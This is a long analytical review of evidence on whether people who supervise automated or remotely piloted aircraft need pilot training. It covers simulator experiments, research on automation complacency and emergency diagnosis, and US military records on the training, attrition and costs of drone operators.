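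Pilots may have had an advantage because they already knew the six flight instruments and because drone pilots had written the answer key. But the experiment left out the situations in which pilots are supposed to do best. Participants did not have to notice problems, because the video stopped whenever a decision was due, or think of solutions, because they were given three options. They had only one aircraft to look after and, as Wheatcroft and colleagues point out, they knew that their choices had no real consequences.

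The study also measured personality. Professional pilots scored lower on neuroticism than the people with neither background, which fits the idea that calmer people are more likely to become pilots or stay in the profession. But none of the personality scores was related to accuracy. More conscientious participants tended to be more confident, which is useful in a supervisor only if the decisions are also right.

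### Whether gamers suit the job

Newspapers and magazines were much less cautious about these results. The London Economic reported that gamers "outperformed qualified pilots" in a series of risky tasks. General Aviation News, in *Do gamers make better drone pilots?* (2017), said that gamers could make better drone pilots than general aviation pilots. Smithsonian magazine, in *Do Gamers Make Better Drone Operators Than Pilots?*, suggested that future drone pilots might be gamers.

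Gamers got fewer decisions right on average than either group of pilots, though not significantly fewer, so the paper doesn't support the claim that gamers outperformed pilots. Gamers got more decisions right than people who neither flew nor played games, but nearly all of that lead came from low-danger decisions, and at high danger they did no better.

The researchers did claim that gamers judged their confidence better. Medical Xpress (2017) quotes Jacqueline Wheatcroft as saying that they were "less overconfident in their decision judgements". This claim rests on the last column of the table, where gamers have the highest correlation. Yet the groups did not differ significantly on this measure, and there was no sign that danger affected them differently. Each person's correlation at high danger comes from only seven answers. At low danger the order was reversed, with gamers at 0.21 and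 professional pilots at 0.57.

Correlation is also a poor measure of overconfidence. Someone who rates every right answer 10 and every wrong answer 9 has a perfect correlation but is badly overconfident. A more direct check is to compare how sure people were with how often they were right. This means treating a rating of 8 as "80% sure", which is only an approximation because the scale wasn't defined that way. By this measure, gamers were the most overconfident group at high danger. They were 78% sure on average and right 59% of the time, a gap of 19 percentage points, compared with 15 for professional pilots, 11 for private pilots and 8 for people with neither background.

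Wheatcroft and colleagues' finding about confidence in automation needs correcting because the scores it compares appear to be sums over different numbers of decisions. They report that people were far more confident when they left the aircraft to its automation (38.3) than when they took over (16.3), and they see this as possible evidence of automation bias, or trusting automation too much. At each level of danger, the two scores add up to a group's total confidence for all seven decisions. Professional pilots, for example, scored 43.6 for automated and 19.2 for manual decisions at low danger. Each decision could score at most 10 points, so roughly five must have been automated and two manual.

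Dividing the scores accordingly removes the effect. At low danger, average confidence was about 7.8 for automated decisions and 8.6 for manual ones. At high danger, the averages were about 7.5 and 7.4. The study therefore offers no good evidence that participants, pilots or not, trusted the automation too much.

Wheatcroft and colleagues cite earlier laboratory work in which gamers reacted faster and could track more moving targets. Ferraro, Mouloua and colleagues found that gaming experience predicted both performance and workload in simulated search and rescue missions (*Gaming experience predicts UAS operator performance and workload*, 2022). These findings make gamers reasonable candidates for training, but they don't show that gamers are better supervisors than pilots, and gaming does little to teach airspace rules or radio procedure.

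### Watching aircraft that fly themselves

In *The Effect of Pilot and Air Traffic Control Experiences*, Reynolds (2009) tested 24 students at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University on a task with no hand-flying. Their average age was 22. Eight were learning to fly, eight were training as air traffic controllers, and a comparison group of eight studied human factors, the science of how people work with machines. Liu, Reynolds and colleagues (2013) later published the experiment in a journal as *Effect of Pilot and Air Traffic Control Experiences and Automation Management Strategies*.

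The simulator had two screens. One showed a map on which the aircraft followed preset waypoints, and the other showed photographs the aircraft took. Software drew a red box around any vehicle it classified as a threat, and it was right 80% of the time. The participants' main task was to check these classifications and correct the mistakes.

Twice in each mission, an intruding aircraft also appeared on the map, and participants had to click on it and type a code. A status light sometimes changed from green to yellow or red, and they had to respond with a click and a string of numbers. Everyone had an instructional session and five minutes of hands-on practice.

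Each participant flew one mission under management by consent and one under management by exception, in random order. Under consent, the software waited for the participant to accept or reject each image. Under exception, it processed an image automatically after 15 seconds unless the participant acted first or pressed a hold button. Participants received $15 each, and the best performer won $100.

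| Measure | Flight students | Controller students | Human factors students | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images handled correctly | 97.5% | 91.1% | 98.0% | 0.10 |
| Seconds per image | 4.1 | 3.3 | 3.4 | 0.23 |
| Seconds to deal with an intruder | 8.9 | 6.3 | 6.5 | 0.26 |
| Seconds to answer the status light | 8.6 | 8.1 | 8.1 | 0.84 |
| Workload (higher is harder) | 27 | 46 | 42 | 0.05 |
| Self-rated awareness, of 5 | 4.1 | 4.2 | 4.1 | 0.93 |

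Reynolds had expected flight students to be the most accurate and controller students the fastest. No difference between the groups was statistically significant, though workload came close (p = 0.053). Flight students found the same missions easier, and Reynolds suggests that they were comparing the missions with flying a real aircraft. They were the slowest group on average on the three timed tasks, although by small margins except on the intruder task.

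The two management modes made no significant difference either, because participants dealt with an image in less than four seconds on average, and none waited more than once for the software to act at 15 seconds. In practice, both missions used management by consent, so the experiment couldn't show whether pilots or controllers are better at supervising by exception.

Computer habits may have mattered more than aviation training. The two best performers were the only participants who played computer games for more than five hours a week, and the better of the two had no aviation training. The third-best performer didn't play games but used a computer for more hours a week than anyone else. Three people are too few to support a firm conclusion, but the explanation is plausible because the task consisted of looking at a screen and clicking quickly.

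### Why no significant difference does not mean no difference

This experiment was too small to show that pilots, controllers and everyone else supervise equally well. With eight people in each group, even a large real difference can fail to reach statistical significance. Reynolds calculated the statistical power of his comparisons between the groups, meaning the chance of detecting a difference of the size he observed. It ranged from 6% to 57%, while researchers usually aim for 80%.

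Flight students took an average of 2.4 seconds longer to respond to intruders than human factors students, who couldn't fly. Based on Reynolds's figures, the 95% confidence interval runs from flight students being about one second faster to about six seconds slower. An aircraft at 100 knots covers roughly 1,000 feet in six seconds, so the experiment can't rule out a difference that would matter to a supervisor.

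The thesis reports that background explained less than 1% of the variation in image accuracy, but the sums of squares in the same table, which measure variation between and within the groups, give about 20%. Most of that came from the controller students' lower score. The difference is not negligible, though in a group of eight it could be due to chance.

To show that groups are equivalent, researchers must first decide how large a difference would be harmless, then collect enough data to exclude anything larger. If a difference of one second either way were acceptable for intruders, a rough calculation from Reynolds's data suggests the study would need about 200 people in each group. The same caution applies to opinion surveys. AVweb's *Study Finds Collegiate Pilots Neutral on UAS Autonomy* reports on student pilots' attitudes to autonomous drones, but Ozyurek, who wrote the study, described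 the nonsignificant findings as "inconclusive rather than as evidence of equivalence or indifference", a much weaker claim than the headline's "neutral".

Reynolds acknowledges that his participants acted "more as responders rather than troubleshooters", a problem that more participants would not have solved. They didn't have to reroute an aircraft around weather, deal with a lost link or work out why a system had failed, so they had little use for knowledge of aviation. Nearly everyone in two of the three groups also handled the images almost perfectly, which left little room to do better. He recommends tests with unexpected events and in-flight planning. The flight students were early in their careers, so their results may not apply to a captain with thousands of hours.

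### Automation or knowledge

The averages move in the direction the sceptics predict. Pilots steered better than untrained people. On the decisions in the Liverpool flight, professional pilots outscored people with neither background by about two-thirds of a standard deviation, a moderate but uncertain difference. On Reynolds's monitoring task, flight students were no more accurate than human factors students and were somewhat slower.

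However, these experiments differed in more than their level of automation. The professional pilots in Wheatcroft and colleagues' study were 46 on average and flew or taught for a living, whereas Reynolds's flight students were about 22. The Liverpool flight also required some knowledge of how aircraft and airspace work, while anyone could learn Reynolds's task in a few minutes. Perhaps pilots lose their advantage when a task no longer requires aviation knowledge, regardless of the level of automation. In that case, a highly automated aircraft could still need a knowledgeable supervisor.

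An experiment could separate the two explanations by having the same people use one station at several levels of automation, with problems that require equal knowledge at each level. It would also have to train the non-pilots properly. Wheatcroft and colleagues gave them a briefing and a short practice flight, and Reynolds gave them an instructional session and five minutes at the controls. Both studies therefore compared what people could do on roughly their first day. No company would put someone in charge of a cargo aircraft after so little preparation, and a few weeks of training might or might not close a gap of two decisions in 21.

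## Experiments on complacency and response to failures

None of those experiments tested all three steps of a supervisor's response to a failure, which are noticing that something has changed, working out the cause and choosing what to do. In the icing example, a supervisor who notices the falling airspeed still has to tell ice from a weak engine and decide whether to descend into warmer air or divert. Flight training could help a lot with one step and hardly at all with another, so an experiment's result may depend on which step it tests.

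### Sixteen pilots, sixteen non-pilots and four failures

Williams (2012), in *An Investigation of Sensory Information, Levels of Automation, and Piloting Experience*, had pilots and non-pilots supervise the same simulated uncrewed aircraft, then made parts of it fail. He recruited 32 people around Oklahoma City. Sixteen held at least a private pilot licence and had flown between 73 and 3,000 hours (median 265). The other 16 had never piloted an aircraft. None had operated an uncrewed aircraft before. The groups also differed in age and sex, as the pilots were older on average (28 against 24) and included more men (12 against 7).

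Each person flew one route of about 60 miles, which took around 40 minutes. In each group, half the people had an aircraft that followed its waypoints automatically, and the other half commanded every heading and altitude by clicking buttons on the screen. Half had a silent station, and the rest could hear engine noise and a beeping alarm. Crossing group, control method and sound gave eight combinations, with only four people in each.

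Before the flight, Williams told participants that the data link, altitude control, heading control or engine might fail, but only the heading control and engine did. Each flight had four failures, two on the second leg and two on the third. After an engine failure, the engine speed on the screen turned red once it fell below 2,000 revolutions per minute. After a heading failure, the aircraft drifted from its commanded heading, and the heading number turned red once the gap reached 10 degrees. At stations with sound, an alarm went off when either number turned red.

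The correct response to every failure was to click a "recovery" button next to the affected reading, so participants did not have to diagnose the problem or choose between responses. They still had to notice the failure, watch for traffic within five miles and 1,000 feet, and occasionally state the direction of their starting point.

| Measure | Pilots compared with non-pilots |
|---|---|
| Responding to an engine failure within 5 seconds | No significant difference |
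| Responding to a heading failure before the warning | 3 of 16 pilots, no non-pilots |
| Keeping to the route in automatic flight | No difference |
| Keeping to the route when commanding headings | Pilots significantly closer |
| Calling out nearby traffic | One person in each group missed it |
| Judging the direction of the starting point | No significant difference |

Sound affected responses to the engine failures more than flying experience did. Four of the 16 people at silent stations took longer than five seconds to respond, while everyone with sound responded within five seconds. Williams couldn't tell whether the alarm or the engine noise had helped. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026) describes other non-visual cues as a promising way to keep supervisors aware of hazards. A better alarm would help supervisors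 whether or not they are licensed pilots.

### Pilots corrected small errors that others let pass

The clearest difference between the groups was in how they handled an initial heading error that was not caused by a failure. The aircraft started out pointing about three degrees to the left of its course and would miss the next waypoint by about 0.8 miles without a correction. All the pilots who commanded their own headings corrected the error, but several non-pilots did nothing for the whole leg. On the second leg, many non-pilots but no pilots also left the aircraft off course after recovering from a heading failure.

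In this condition, which Williams called "manual", both groups entered headings with a mouse rather than a joystick, so the pilots' better results can't be due to handling skill. This doesn't fit the sceptics' expectation that pilots do better mainly when a task involves hand control.

Williams found it hard to believe that only the pilots had noticed the drift, and a box on the screen showed how far the aircraft was from its route. Perhaps the non-pilots thought that 0.8 miles was close enough. Their instructions were to keep the aircraft progressing along the route, with no limit on how far it could stray. If so, an employer could fix the problem by stating a limit. But correcting a small error without being told to is also the kind of professional discipline that people who favour pilots have in mind. Williams couldn't say whether the pilots had learned this discipline in training or already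 had it.

Pilots who commanded their own headings adjusted the map's zoom more than anyone else, mostly to follow the route closely. One of them zoomed in to a range of one mile and so didn't see the approaching traffic. The non-pilot who missed the traffic had it on the screen but seemed to be looking at another part of the display.

### Three pilots who beat the warning

Before the warning, the only sign of the heading failure was a growing gap between the commanded and actual headings. Three of the eight pilots at silent stations pressed the recovery button during that time. None of the eight pilots with sound did so, and neither did any of the non-pilots. People who favour using pilots as supervisors predict this kind of early response. Darby (2012), in *Sensational Development*, a summary for the Flight Safety Foundation, followed Williams in attributing it to "a significant proportion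 of pilots", although only three of the 16 pilots responded this way.

However, Williams also saw people in both groups place the cursor over the button and wait for the warning, so they had noticed the drift too. The number of early clicks therefore reflects who was willing to act before the warning, and is a poor guide to who noticed the problem first. Waiting was reasonable, because the instructions described the red numbers as the sign of a failure. An aircraft also takes several seconds to reach a new heading in a normal turn, so a gap between the two numbers doesn't always mean something is wrong. Pilots who expected an alarm may have had even less reason to act early.

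On a real flight, the best time to act depends on the consequences of acting. An unnecessary click on Williams's recovery button did no harm, but an unnecessary diversion delays the cargo and adds to a controller's work. Studies of early responses should therefore count false alarms as well as failures caught early.

### What a sample of 32 can bear

Williams reports a chi-square of 9.93 for the early responses, with a p-value of 0.019. A chi-square test measures how far counts depart from those expected by chance. This one compares all four groups at once (pilots and non-pilots, with and without sound), so the low p-value is evidence only that the groups differ somewhere. The test also uses an approximation that works badly when expected counts are small. With three early responders across four equal groups, the expected number in each group was less than one.

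Fisher's exact test avoids this approximation by calculating the probability of every possible split. Williams does not report the p-values in the table, which come from applying the two-sided test to his counts.

| Comparison | Counts | p |
|---|---|---|
| Early response to heading failure, all four groups | 3, 0, 0 and 0 of 8 | 0.045 |
| Pilots and non-pilots at silent stations | 3 of 8 and 0 of 8 | 0.20 |
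| All pilots and all non-pilots | 3 of 16 and 0 of 16 | 0.23 |
| Pilots without and with sound | 3 of 8 and 0 of 8 | 0.20 |
| Late response to engine failure, without and with sound | 4 of 16 and 0 of 16 | 0.10 |

The most relevant comparison for licensing is between the eight pilots and eight non-pilots at silent stations. If three of those 16 people were going to act early whatever their background, all three would end up in the same group by chance one time in five. With groups this small, if no non-pilots responded early, at least five pilots would have had to do so to bring the p-value below 0.05.

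The difference could still be real and large. The 95% confidence interval for three out of eight is about 9% to 76%. If the true rates of early response were 38% for pilots and 10% for non-pilots, a study would need about 40 people in each silent group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

The engine failures are even less useful for comparing pilots with non-pilots, because only four people responded late. Even if all four had been non-pilots, Fisher's test would have given a p-value of 0.10. Williams could not have found a significant effect of flying experience with that test, however the late responses were divided between the two groups.

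The perfect score at stations with sound also warrants caution. All 16 people responded in time, but the true miss rate could still be as high as about 17%, since at that rate a group of 16 would have no misses about once in 20 experiments. An airline or cargo company could hardly accept a supervisor who responded late to one engine failure in six.

With two groups of 16, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference on a continuous measure, such as workload ratings, only if the difference is at least about one standard deviation. A difference that large would put the average pilot ahead of 84% of non-pilots. Flight training could have a smaller but still useful effect, and Williams would probably have missed it. But his test statistics imply that, among participants who commanded their own headings, pilots and non-pilots differed in path-keeping by more than one standard deviation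 on both legs.

### Why automation did not make people complacent

Williams expected people with automatic flight to become complacent, respond more slowly to failures and perhaps miss more traffic. He found no sign of this. People with automatic flight reported less time pressure than those who commanded their own headings, but did not respond to failures any worse. He suggests the flight may have been too short or the task too simple to make them complacent.

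An older experiment makes the second explanation more likely. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had 40 people perform a flight simulation on a personal computer in four 30-minute sessions. Participants tracked a target by hand, managed fuel, and had to catch any system malfunctions that an automated routine missed. The routine detected the same proportion of malfunctions throughout in one condition and alternated between low and high reliability every 10 minutes in the other.

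After about 20 minutes, people whose automation had constant reliability were much worse at catching its failures than people whose automation varied in reliability. Since complacency appeared so quickly, the 40-minute length of Williams's flight can't be the whole explanation. But when monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, and varying the automation's reliability made no difference.

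Williams's participants in automatic flight were close to that last condition. They watched a map and a few readings and answered an occasional question, but they did not steer the aircraft. They also knew that failures might occur and experienced four in 40 minutes, so they had little opportunity to learn to trust the aircraft. The Caravan's supervisor, by contrast, might see no serious failure for months.

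A supervisor with one quiet aircraft has few distractions, although their vigilance will still decline over time. Supervising six aircraft and several radio frequencies involves competing tasks of the kind that led to complacency in Parasuraman and colleagues' experiment. Giving each supervisor more aircraft may therefore reduce how often they check each one by more than the extra workload alone would suggest. Companies could try planting simulated faults in ordinary shifts to imitate the variable reliability that kept people alert, provided that supervisors could never confuse a planted fault with a real one.

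### Whether expertise protects against complacency

Having seen automation fail, or trained for it, may not make an experienced pilot check it more carefully. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded from a review of the research that complacency occurs in both novices and experts and that simple practice doesn't overcome it. They also found that automation bias affects both groups, whether people work alone or in teams, and that training and instructions don't prevent it. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (2019), which introduces a scale for measuring people's tendency towards complacency, also cites studies that observed it in experts and novices.

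Licensed pilots are also susceptible to complacency. *The Impact of Automation Failure on Unmanned Aircraft System Operators’ Performance* (2025) describes an experiment in which instrument-rated pilots flew the final descent of a simulated lunar landing. Despite their instrument ratings, they were worse at identifying failures when failures were less frequent. The same paper recounts the 2009 crash of Turkish Airlines flight 1951, in which the pilots' trust in the automation kept them from detecting a faulty altimeter in time. One accident can't show how often this happens, but this one involved airline pilots, who are among the most thoroughly licensed.

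These findings undermine the argument that a licence prevents complacency. They don't establish that pilots and non-pilots are equally complacent, because complacency could occur in both groups and still be twice as common in one. To compare them, researchers would have to give both groups the same task with the same automation, and enough time to get used to it. The review also weakens the case for replacing the licence with a short course on the dangers of trusting automation.

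Complacency is also difficult to measure. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* notes that researchers have often inferred it from a missed failure or a slow response. But somebody can check a reading regularly and still misjudge it, or rarely check it and happen to look at the right moment. Williams likewise recorded button clicks rather than how often people looked at each reading.

Eye tracking comes closer to measuring what people check. In *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, Ficarella, Maille and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 12 volunteers aged 24 to 31 as they supervised a simplified autopilot for about 90 minutes. The altitude, speed, heading and flap readings fluctuated constantly. Every 8 to 92 seconds, the autopilot made a larger change, and participants had to spot it and judge whether it went in the same direction as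 the previous one.

People reacted more slowly when they had waited longer, although the longest wait was only about a minute and a half. They also looked around the display less when they were less engaged or less vigilant. Other eye measurements, including blinks and eyelid opening, helped distinguish low engagement from low vigilance, and some predicted reaction times better than chance. The rule participants had to apply had little to do with flying, so aviation knowledge probably would not have helped them much. A control station might eventually use such measurements to alert a supervisor who had stopped looking, but a laboratory study of 12 people is not enough to design such an alert.

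### Airline pilots and emergencies they have not rehearsed

After noticing a problem, a supervisor has to diagnose it. Pilots are thought to have their greatest advantage when the failure is unfamiliar. Experiments have tested how well airline pilots cope with such failures, but they did not include non-pilots for comparison.

NASA psychologist Steve Casner and airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams tested 18 active Boeing 747 pilots in a high-fidelity simulator. *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a press release from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, reports that all 18 responded correctly when emergencies matched those practised in training. When the same emergencies arose in unfamiliar ways, the pilots often struggled or made critical errors.

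Every participant was a working airline pilot, so holding a licence can't explain why the results differed so much between the two conditions. The pilots knew the right response in both, but in the second they first had to recognise which emergency they were in. Geven commented that people "don't just have these recognition skills". Non-pilots might have done much worse in both conditions, since most would have had no idea how to fly a 747. The experiment doesn't show how much a licence adds, but it is evidence against treating one as proof that someone can handle an unfamiliar failure.

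The way authorities test pilots may be partly responsible. Landman (2018) points out that the regulations require standardised scenarios in the checks pilots take for each type of aircraft, which makes the checks fairly predictable and can make the training for them predictable too. Landman compared pilots who trained in different ways and concluded that unpredictable, varied simulator sessions prepared them better for unexpected situations in flight. The kind of practice pilots get therefore affects their performance even when their qualifications are similar.

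A study by Gillen, which the Flight Safety Foundation describes, separates diagnosis from other skills more clearly. Twenty airline crews flew each of two surprise scenarios. In the high-altitude scenario, ice blocked the pitot system, which supplies the airspeed readings. The automatic flight systems then disengaged, and the crew briefly saw signs of a stall. Raters scored crews from 1, for losing the aircraft, to 5, for excellent handling and diagnosis. A score of 3 met the FAA's standard for the airline transport pilot certificate, the highest US pilot certificate.

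According to the Flight Safety Foundation, identifying the problem was the most important factor in whether crews succeeded in that scenario. A wrong first decision tended to make the situation deteriorate quickly. In the low-altitude scenario, how well crews managed their time was a significant predictor of success. Gillen also found that targeted training could help crews when a shock makes it hard to think. All the crew members were active pilots at a major US airline, so this study, too, compared licensed pilots only with one another.

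Experience may even erode the ability to diagnose problems if most of the cognitive work is automated. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) examined which skills airline pilots keep. According to Inside Science, they distinguished manual skills from cognitive ones such as troubleshooting, and found that pilots who rely too much on automation can lose the critical thinking that helps them adapt to unexpected situations, as Bainbridge had predicted.

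Instrument-rated pilots may never have learned much about automation. Bender (2025) recommends dedicated, in-depth lessons on it and more consistent teaching from instrument instructors, which suggests that pilots with the same rating can have quite different knowledge of it. A supervisor is likely to be confused about what the automation is doing more often than they face any problem covered by stall recovery practice.

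Remote pilots also have a harder time diagnosing problems because they lack bodily cues at a ground station. Alan Hobbs notes in Flight Safety Australia's *The unseen hand* that a remote pilot may not know the aircraft is flying through turbulence or hail, and can't smell smoke.

### Choosing a response when no checklist fits

A correct diagnosis doesn't always make the response obvious. *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events* (Hancock, Cruit and colleagues, 2022), an FAA-funded review, argues that checklists have been useful but can't cover every state an advanced aircraft might get into. As automation handles the common problems, the remaining ones should become rarer and more unusual, and crews will increasingly have to improvise.

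Hancock and colleagues divide the expertise this requires into domain knowledge and judgement. Some of the factors in good judgement don't depend on the domain, so people could develop them in other work. A former emergency dispatcher might be good at deciding which of two aircraft needs attention first, but would still have to learn how much fuel a diversion uses. A licensing system based on this division would test aviation knowledge and judgement separately, rather than assume that flight hours provide both.

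Williams gave participants a single recovery button, so they could not improvise, and neither Wheatcroft and colleagues nor Reynolds asked participants to devise their own plan.

Recent work on uncrewed aircraft gives some idea of how the difficulty grows when several automated tasks fail together. In *The Impact of Automation Failure on Unmanned Aircraft System Operators’ Performance*, researchers in Beijing trained 20 students for 30 to 45 minutes on four tasks and then automated three of them: system monitoring, radio adjustments and fuel management. The students still steered a crosshair by hand. In six-minute trials, the automation failed for one, two or all three tasks, for one to three minutes in total.

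More extensive and more frequent failures increased workload, reduced trust and worsened performance, though some measures levelled off. The experiment included no pilots, so it doesn't show whether they would have coped better. The students knew how to do each task by hand, but a remote supervisor may have no manual method to fall back on and may have to find a command that the automation will still accept.

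Casner's approach would make a better licensing test than a fixed list of emergencies. An examiner could present a lost link or a fuel fault the way applicants had practised it, then repeat the fault later without warning, with different symptoms and a second aircraft needing attention. Some applicants would handle only the rehearsed version, and a pilot licence would not reliably predict which ones.

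## Military records of operators with and without flight training

Participants in those experiments spent an hour or two at a control station, whereas the US armed forces have operated drones for decades, using operators with different backgrounds. The Air Force began with trained pilots for its Predator and the larger Reaper. It later created a direct route for officers new to flying, and in 2016 it admitted its first enlisted trainees. The Army has relied mainly on enlisted soldiers with no flying background. The services' records cover a much longer period than laboratory experiments can, but the groups of operators differ in much more than flight training.

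### How each service chose its operators

*AF RPA Training* (Matwick, 2017), a thesis by an Air Force officer who flew F-16s before moving to drones, traces the Air Force's decision to use pilots as drone operators to General Ronald Fogleman, its chief in the mid-1990s. Fogleman blamed the Army's poor drone safety record partly on the Army's approach. He wanted the Air Force to "treat it like an airplane" and sent instructor pilots to the Predator whether or not they volunteered.

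Weeks attributed the services' different choices to airspace rules. Matwick's history adds a motive that has little to do with skill. One brigadier general warned that if anyone could fly a Predator, the Air Force would give up its authority over air operations to any service that wanted it. In a 1998 survey, most pilots said that training in the T-37, a military jet, was absolutely necessary for the job, a belief that Matwick calls demonstrably false.

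Demand for surveillance in Iraq and Afghanistan eventually forced the Air Force to try training Predator operators who had not qualified as pilots. The first was a lieutenant named Leslie, who had flown solo but left pilot training because of motion sickness. He joined a Predator class without extra preparation and passed. His squadron then refused to let him fly, in part because its database had no category for him, and the Air Force cancelled the trial in 2006. It tried again in 2009 and made this route permanent in 2010.

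The direct route still includes flying, so the Air Force's record provides little evidence about people who have never flown. By 2017, students flew 39 hours in a light aircraft, just short of the minimum for a private licence. They made five solo flights in that time and took the FAA's private pilot knowledge test. They then spent 47 hours in a simulator learning to fly on instruments. The first enlisted trainees flew about 38 hours, according to Air Force Times.

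The Army's first drone operators were five sergeants who bought radio-controlled aircraft kits in the 1980s and learned to fly them from a hobbyist. Later recruits take eight weeks of general instruction, including an FAA knowledge test, and then train for 20 to 25 weeks on the Gray Eagle, a close relative of the Predator. They learn the theory that a private pilot learns but are not required to fly aboard an aircraft.

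Pagan and colleagues report that the Navy required qualified aviators for its larger drones, such as the Triton, while junior and mid-grade enlisted staff operated the smaller Shadow.

### Pass rates on the direct route

Eight of the first ten officers in the 2009 trial passed the initial flying course, a pass rate that Air & Space Forces Magazine described as usual for conventional pilot candidates. Later trainees did worse. Bradley Hoagland, an Air Force colonel at the Brookings Institution, wrote that drone trainees dropped out of flight screening at three times the rate of traditional pilots, the magazine reported, and he blamed poor selection beforehand. Matwick puts attrition at 36% in 2011 and 10% in 2016.

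That improvement doesn't mean that people without flying experience became better at operating drones. According to Matwick, 99% of the attrition occurred in the light-aircraft phase. The Air Force had also raised the flying time in that phase from 18 hours to 39 and let students repeat flights. Students who failed in the light aircraft never got to the drone, so nobody knows how many of them would have made good operators.

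By 2017, 917 people had graduated from the direct route. Some had flown in combat, qualified as instructors or become squadron directors of operations. Their records are good evidence that drone operators don't need full military pilot training. They don't establish that these graduates perform as well as traditional pilots, or that the graduates needed their 39 hours of flight training.

The enlisted programme can't settle this either. Enlisted trainees and officers took the same course, so comparing them shows differences by rank rather than by flying experience. Three of the four people in the first class graduated and one withdrew. One of the three, whom DVIDS, the US military's media service, calls Mike, was a distinguished graduate in a class of mostly recent college graduates. He was apparently the Master Sergeant Mike whom Federal News Network had described as a drone maintainer with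 extensive experience as a private pilot. If so, the most successful enlisted trainee in that class already knew how to fly.

### Two accounts of the 2014 squadron comparison

Major Jack Antedomenico's statement that a private licence is "a necessary foundation" came from a comparison by the 11th Reconnaissance Squadron. He presented it in Orlando in May 2014 at a conference held by the trade association AUVSI. The proceedings (AUVSI, 2014) list his talk as *A Look Into The USAF UAS Pilot Training & Certification Programs*.

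Shephard Media reported that the squadron had compared Predator and Reaper students from the direct route with students from traditional pilot training. The direct-route students needed more check rides, which are flying tests with an examiner. Students usually need an extra check ride because they failed the first, so the result favours traditional training.

Weirauch (2014), in *A Recap on the 2014 AUVSI*, gave nearly the opposite account of Antedomenico's talk. In his version, graduates of the direct route did better than traditional graduates on a course in taking off and landing drones.

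Both accounts could be true if the direct-route students failed more tests early on, practised more as a result and ended up landing better. Or one of the reporters may have misunderstood. Until someone resolves the conflict, the comparison is poor evidence for either side.

Even if Shephard Media's version is right, it doesn't support the claim about a private licence. The direct-route students had already flown for between 18 and 39 hours, depending on when they trained, and the traditional students had completed a full military course. If the direct-route students did worse, that suggests it helps to have flown more than a private licence requires. To find out whether a private licence is necessary, the squadron would have needed a third group that had never flown.

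Check ride results also depend on an examiner's judgement. Matwick writes that the drone community was at first sceptical of the young direct-route graduates. Examiners who knew a student's background and expected problems may have been quicker to fail that student.

### What the training costs

According to a 2012 presentation cited by Pagan and colleagues, training a naval aviator costs about $1 million, and the aviator then still needs a drone course, while training a Shadow operator costs about $347,000 and takes ten weeks. Coyne (2025) puts the cost of a Navy pilot at $250,000 by the start of primary flight training, rising quickly after that as students move to more expensive aircraft.

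The Shadow figure is hard to reconcile with Matwick's estimate of $157,000 for an Army Gray Eagle operator, who trains about three times as long. The two sources must be counting different things, so comparing costs within a single source is safer. The table uses Matwick's figures.

| Training | Flying on board | Cost per student |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force pilot training, then Reaper course | Full military course | $780,000 |
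| Air Force direct route, then Reaper course | 39 hours | $285,000 |
| Army general course, then Gray Eagle course | None | $157,000 |

Replacing full pilot training with the direct route saves nearly half a million dollars per person. Removing the remaining 39 hours would save far less, because the light-aircraft phase costs $10,000, less than a tenth of the $128,000 gap between the last two rows. Most of that gap comes from the Reaper course, which costs $80,000 more than the Gray Eagle course and covers more types of mission, such as combat search and rescue.

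Trainee failures are an easily overlooked drawback of a short flying course. With attrition at 36%, the Air Force had to start about 156 trainees for every 100 graduates, compared with about 111 at 10%.

These figures are approximate because the Air Force command in charge of the Reaper course did not know its exact cost. Matwick estimated it from a published price per flight hour and the Army's hourly cost of instruction.

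### Who the operators were and how much they practised

The early Predator pilots were an unrepresentative sample of pilots. Many had not volunteered, and Matwick says other flying units sent their poor performers to the Predator. The officers in the 2009 trial, by contrast, were volunteers, and the Air Force picked 20 of them from more than 70. If direct-route graduates performed as well as those early pilots, one reason could be that the graduates wanted the job.

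Aptitude tests also make the comparison harder to interpret, because people who pass them may do well with or without flight training. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Growing the Enlisted RPA Pilot Force* reports that the Air Force advanced 305 of more than 800 applicants for one intake of enlisted pilots. The Army requires its drone operators to score at least 105 in surveillance and communications on the military entrance test, the highest score it requires in that category for any job. According to Coyne, the Air Force and Navy use spatial ability tests to select both crewed-aircraft pilots and drone operators.

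Pilots on loan from crewed aircraft also tended to leave once they had gained experience. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that they made up 42% of the Air Force's drone pilots at the end of 2013, counting recent graduates of traditional pilot training on temporary tours, but only 17% by September 2018. Any improvement in the force over those years may have come from people staying longer.

Both the Army and the Air Force have a problem with lack of practice. *Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2015), a Government Accountability Office (GAO) report, cites an Army review that found most pilots in certain units did not complete fundamental training tasks in 2014. In a sample from seven Air Force units, only 35% of pilots had completed the training for all their missions, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. Matwick adds that 86 of the Army's 104 Shadow units flew less than the required minimum.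 An Army operator who makes a mistake after months without flying may simply be out of practice.

Army and Air Force operators also do different jobs. Air Force crews often control aircraft by satellite from the United States and specialise in either flying or operating the sensors. Army operators learn both, deploy with their units and do some of the maintenance. Their Gray Eagles flew almost entirely in combat zones or restricted airspace when Matwick was writing, so the Army operators' record is of limited use for judging a cargo supervisor who has to deal with civilian traffic and controllers every day.

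One U.S. Air Force programme avoided several of these problems by adding flights in a light aircraft to the training for a single type of drone, the large Global Hawk surveillance aircraft. The Air Force reported better grades for airmanship and fewer downgrades on check rides. But only two classes had taken part, and the wing that reported the improvement had worked hard to set up the programme. If the graders knew which students had flown, their expectations could have affected the marks.

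### From landing by hand to automatic landing

Neither service had its less experienced operators land the aircraft. The first direct-route Reaper students had extra time in their course but did not learn to take off or land, because a separate crew near the runway handled both. Lieutenant Colonel Nathan Hansen, whose squadron trained them, told the U.S. Air Force that the service could teach people with no aircraft experience because "they will never come in contact with the Earth with the aircraft".

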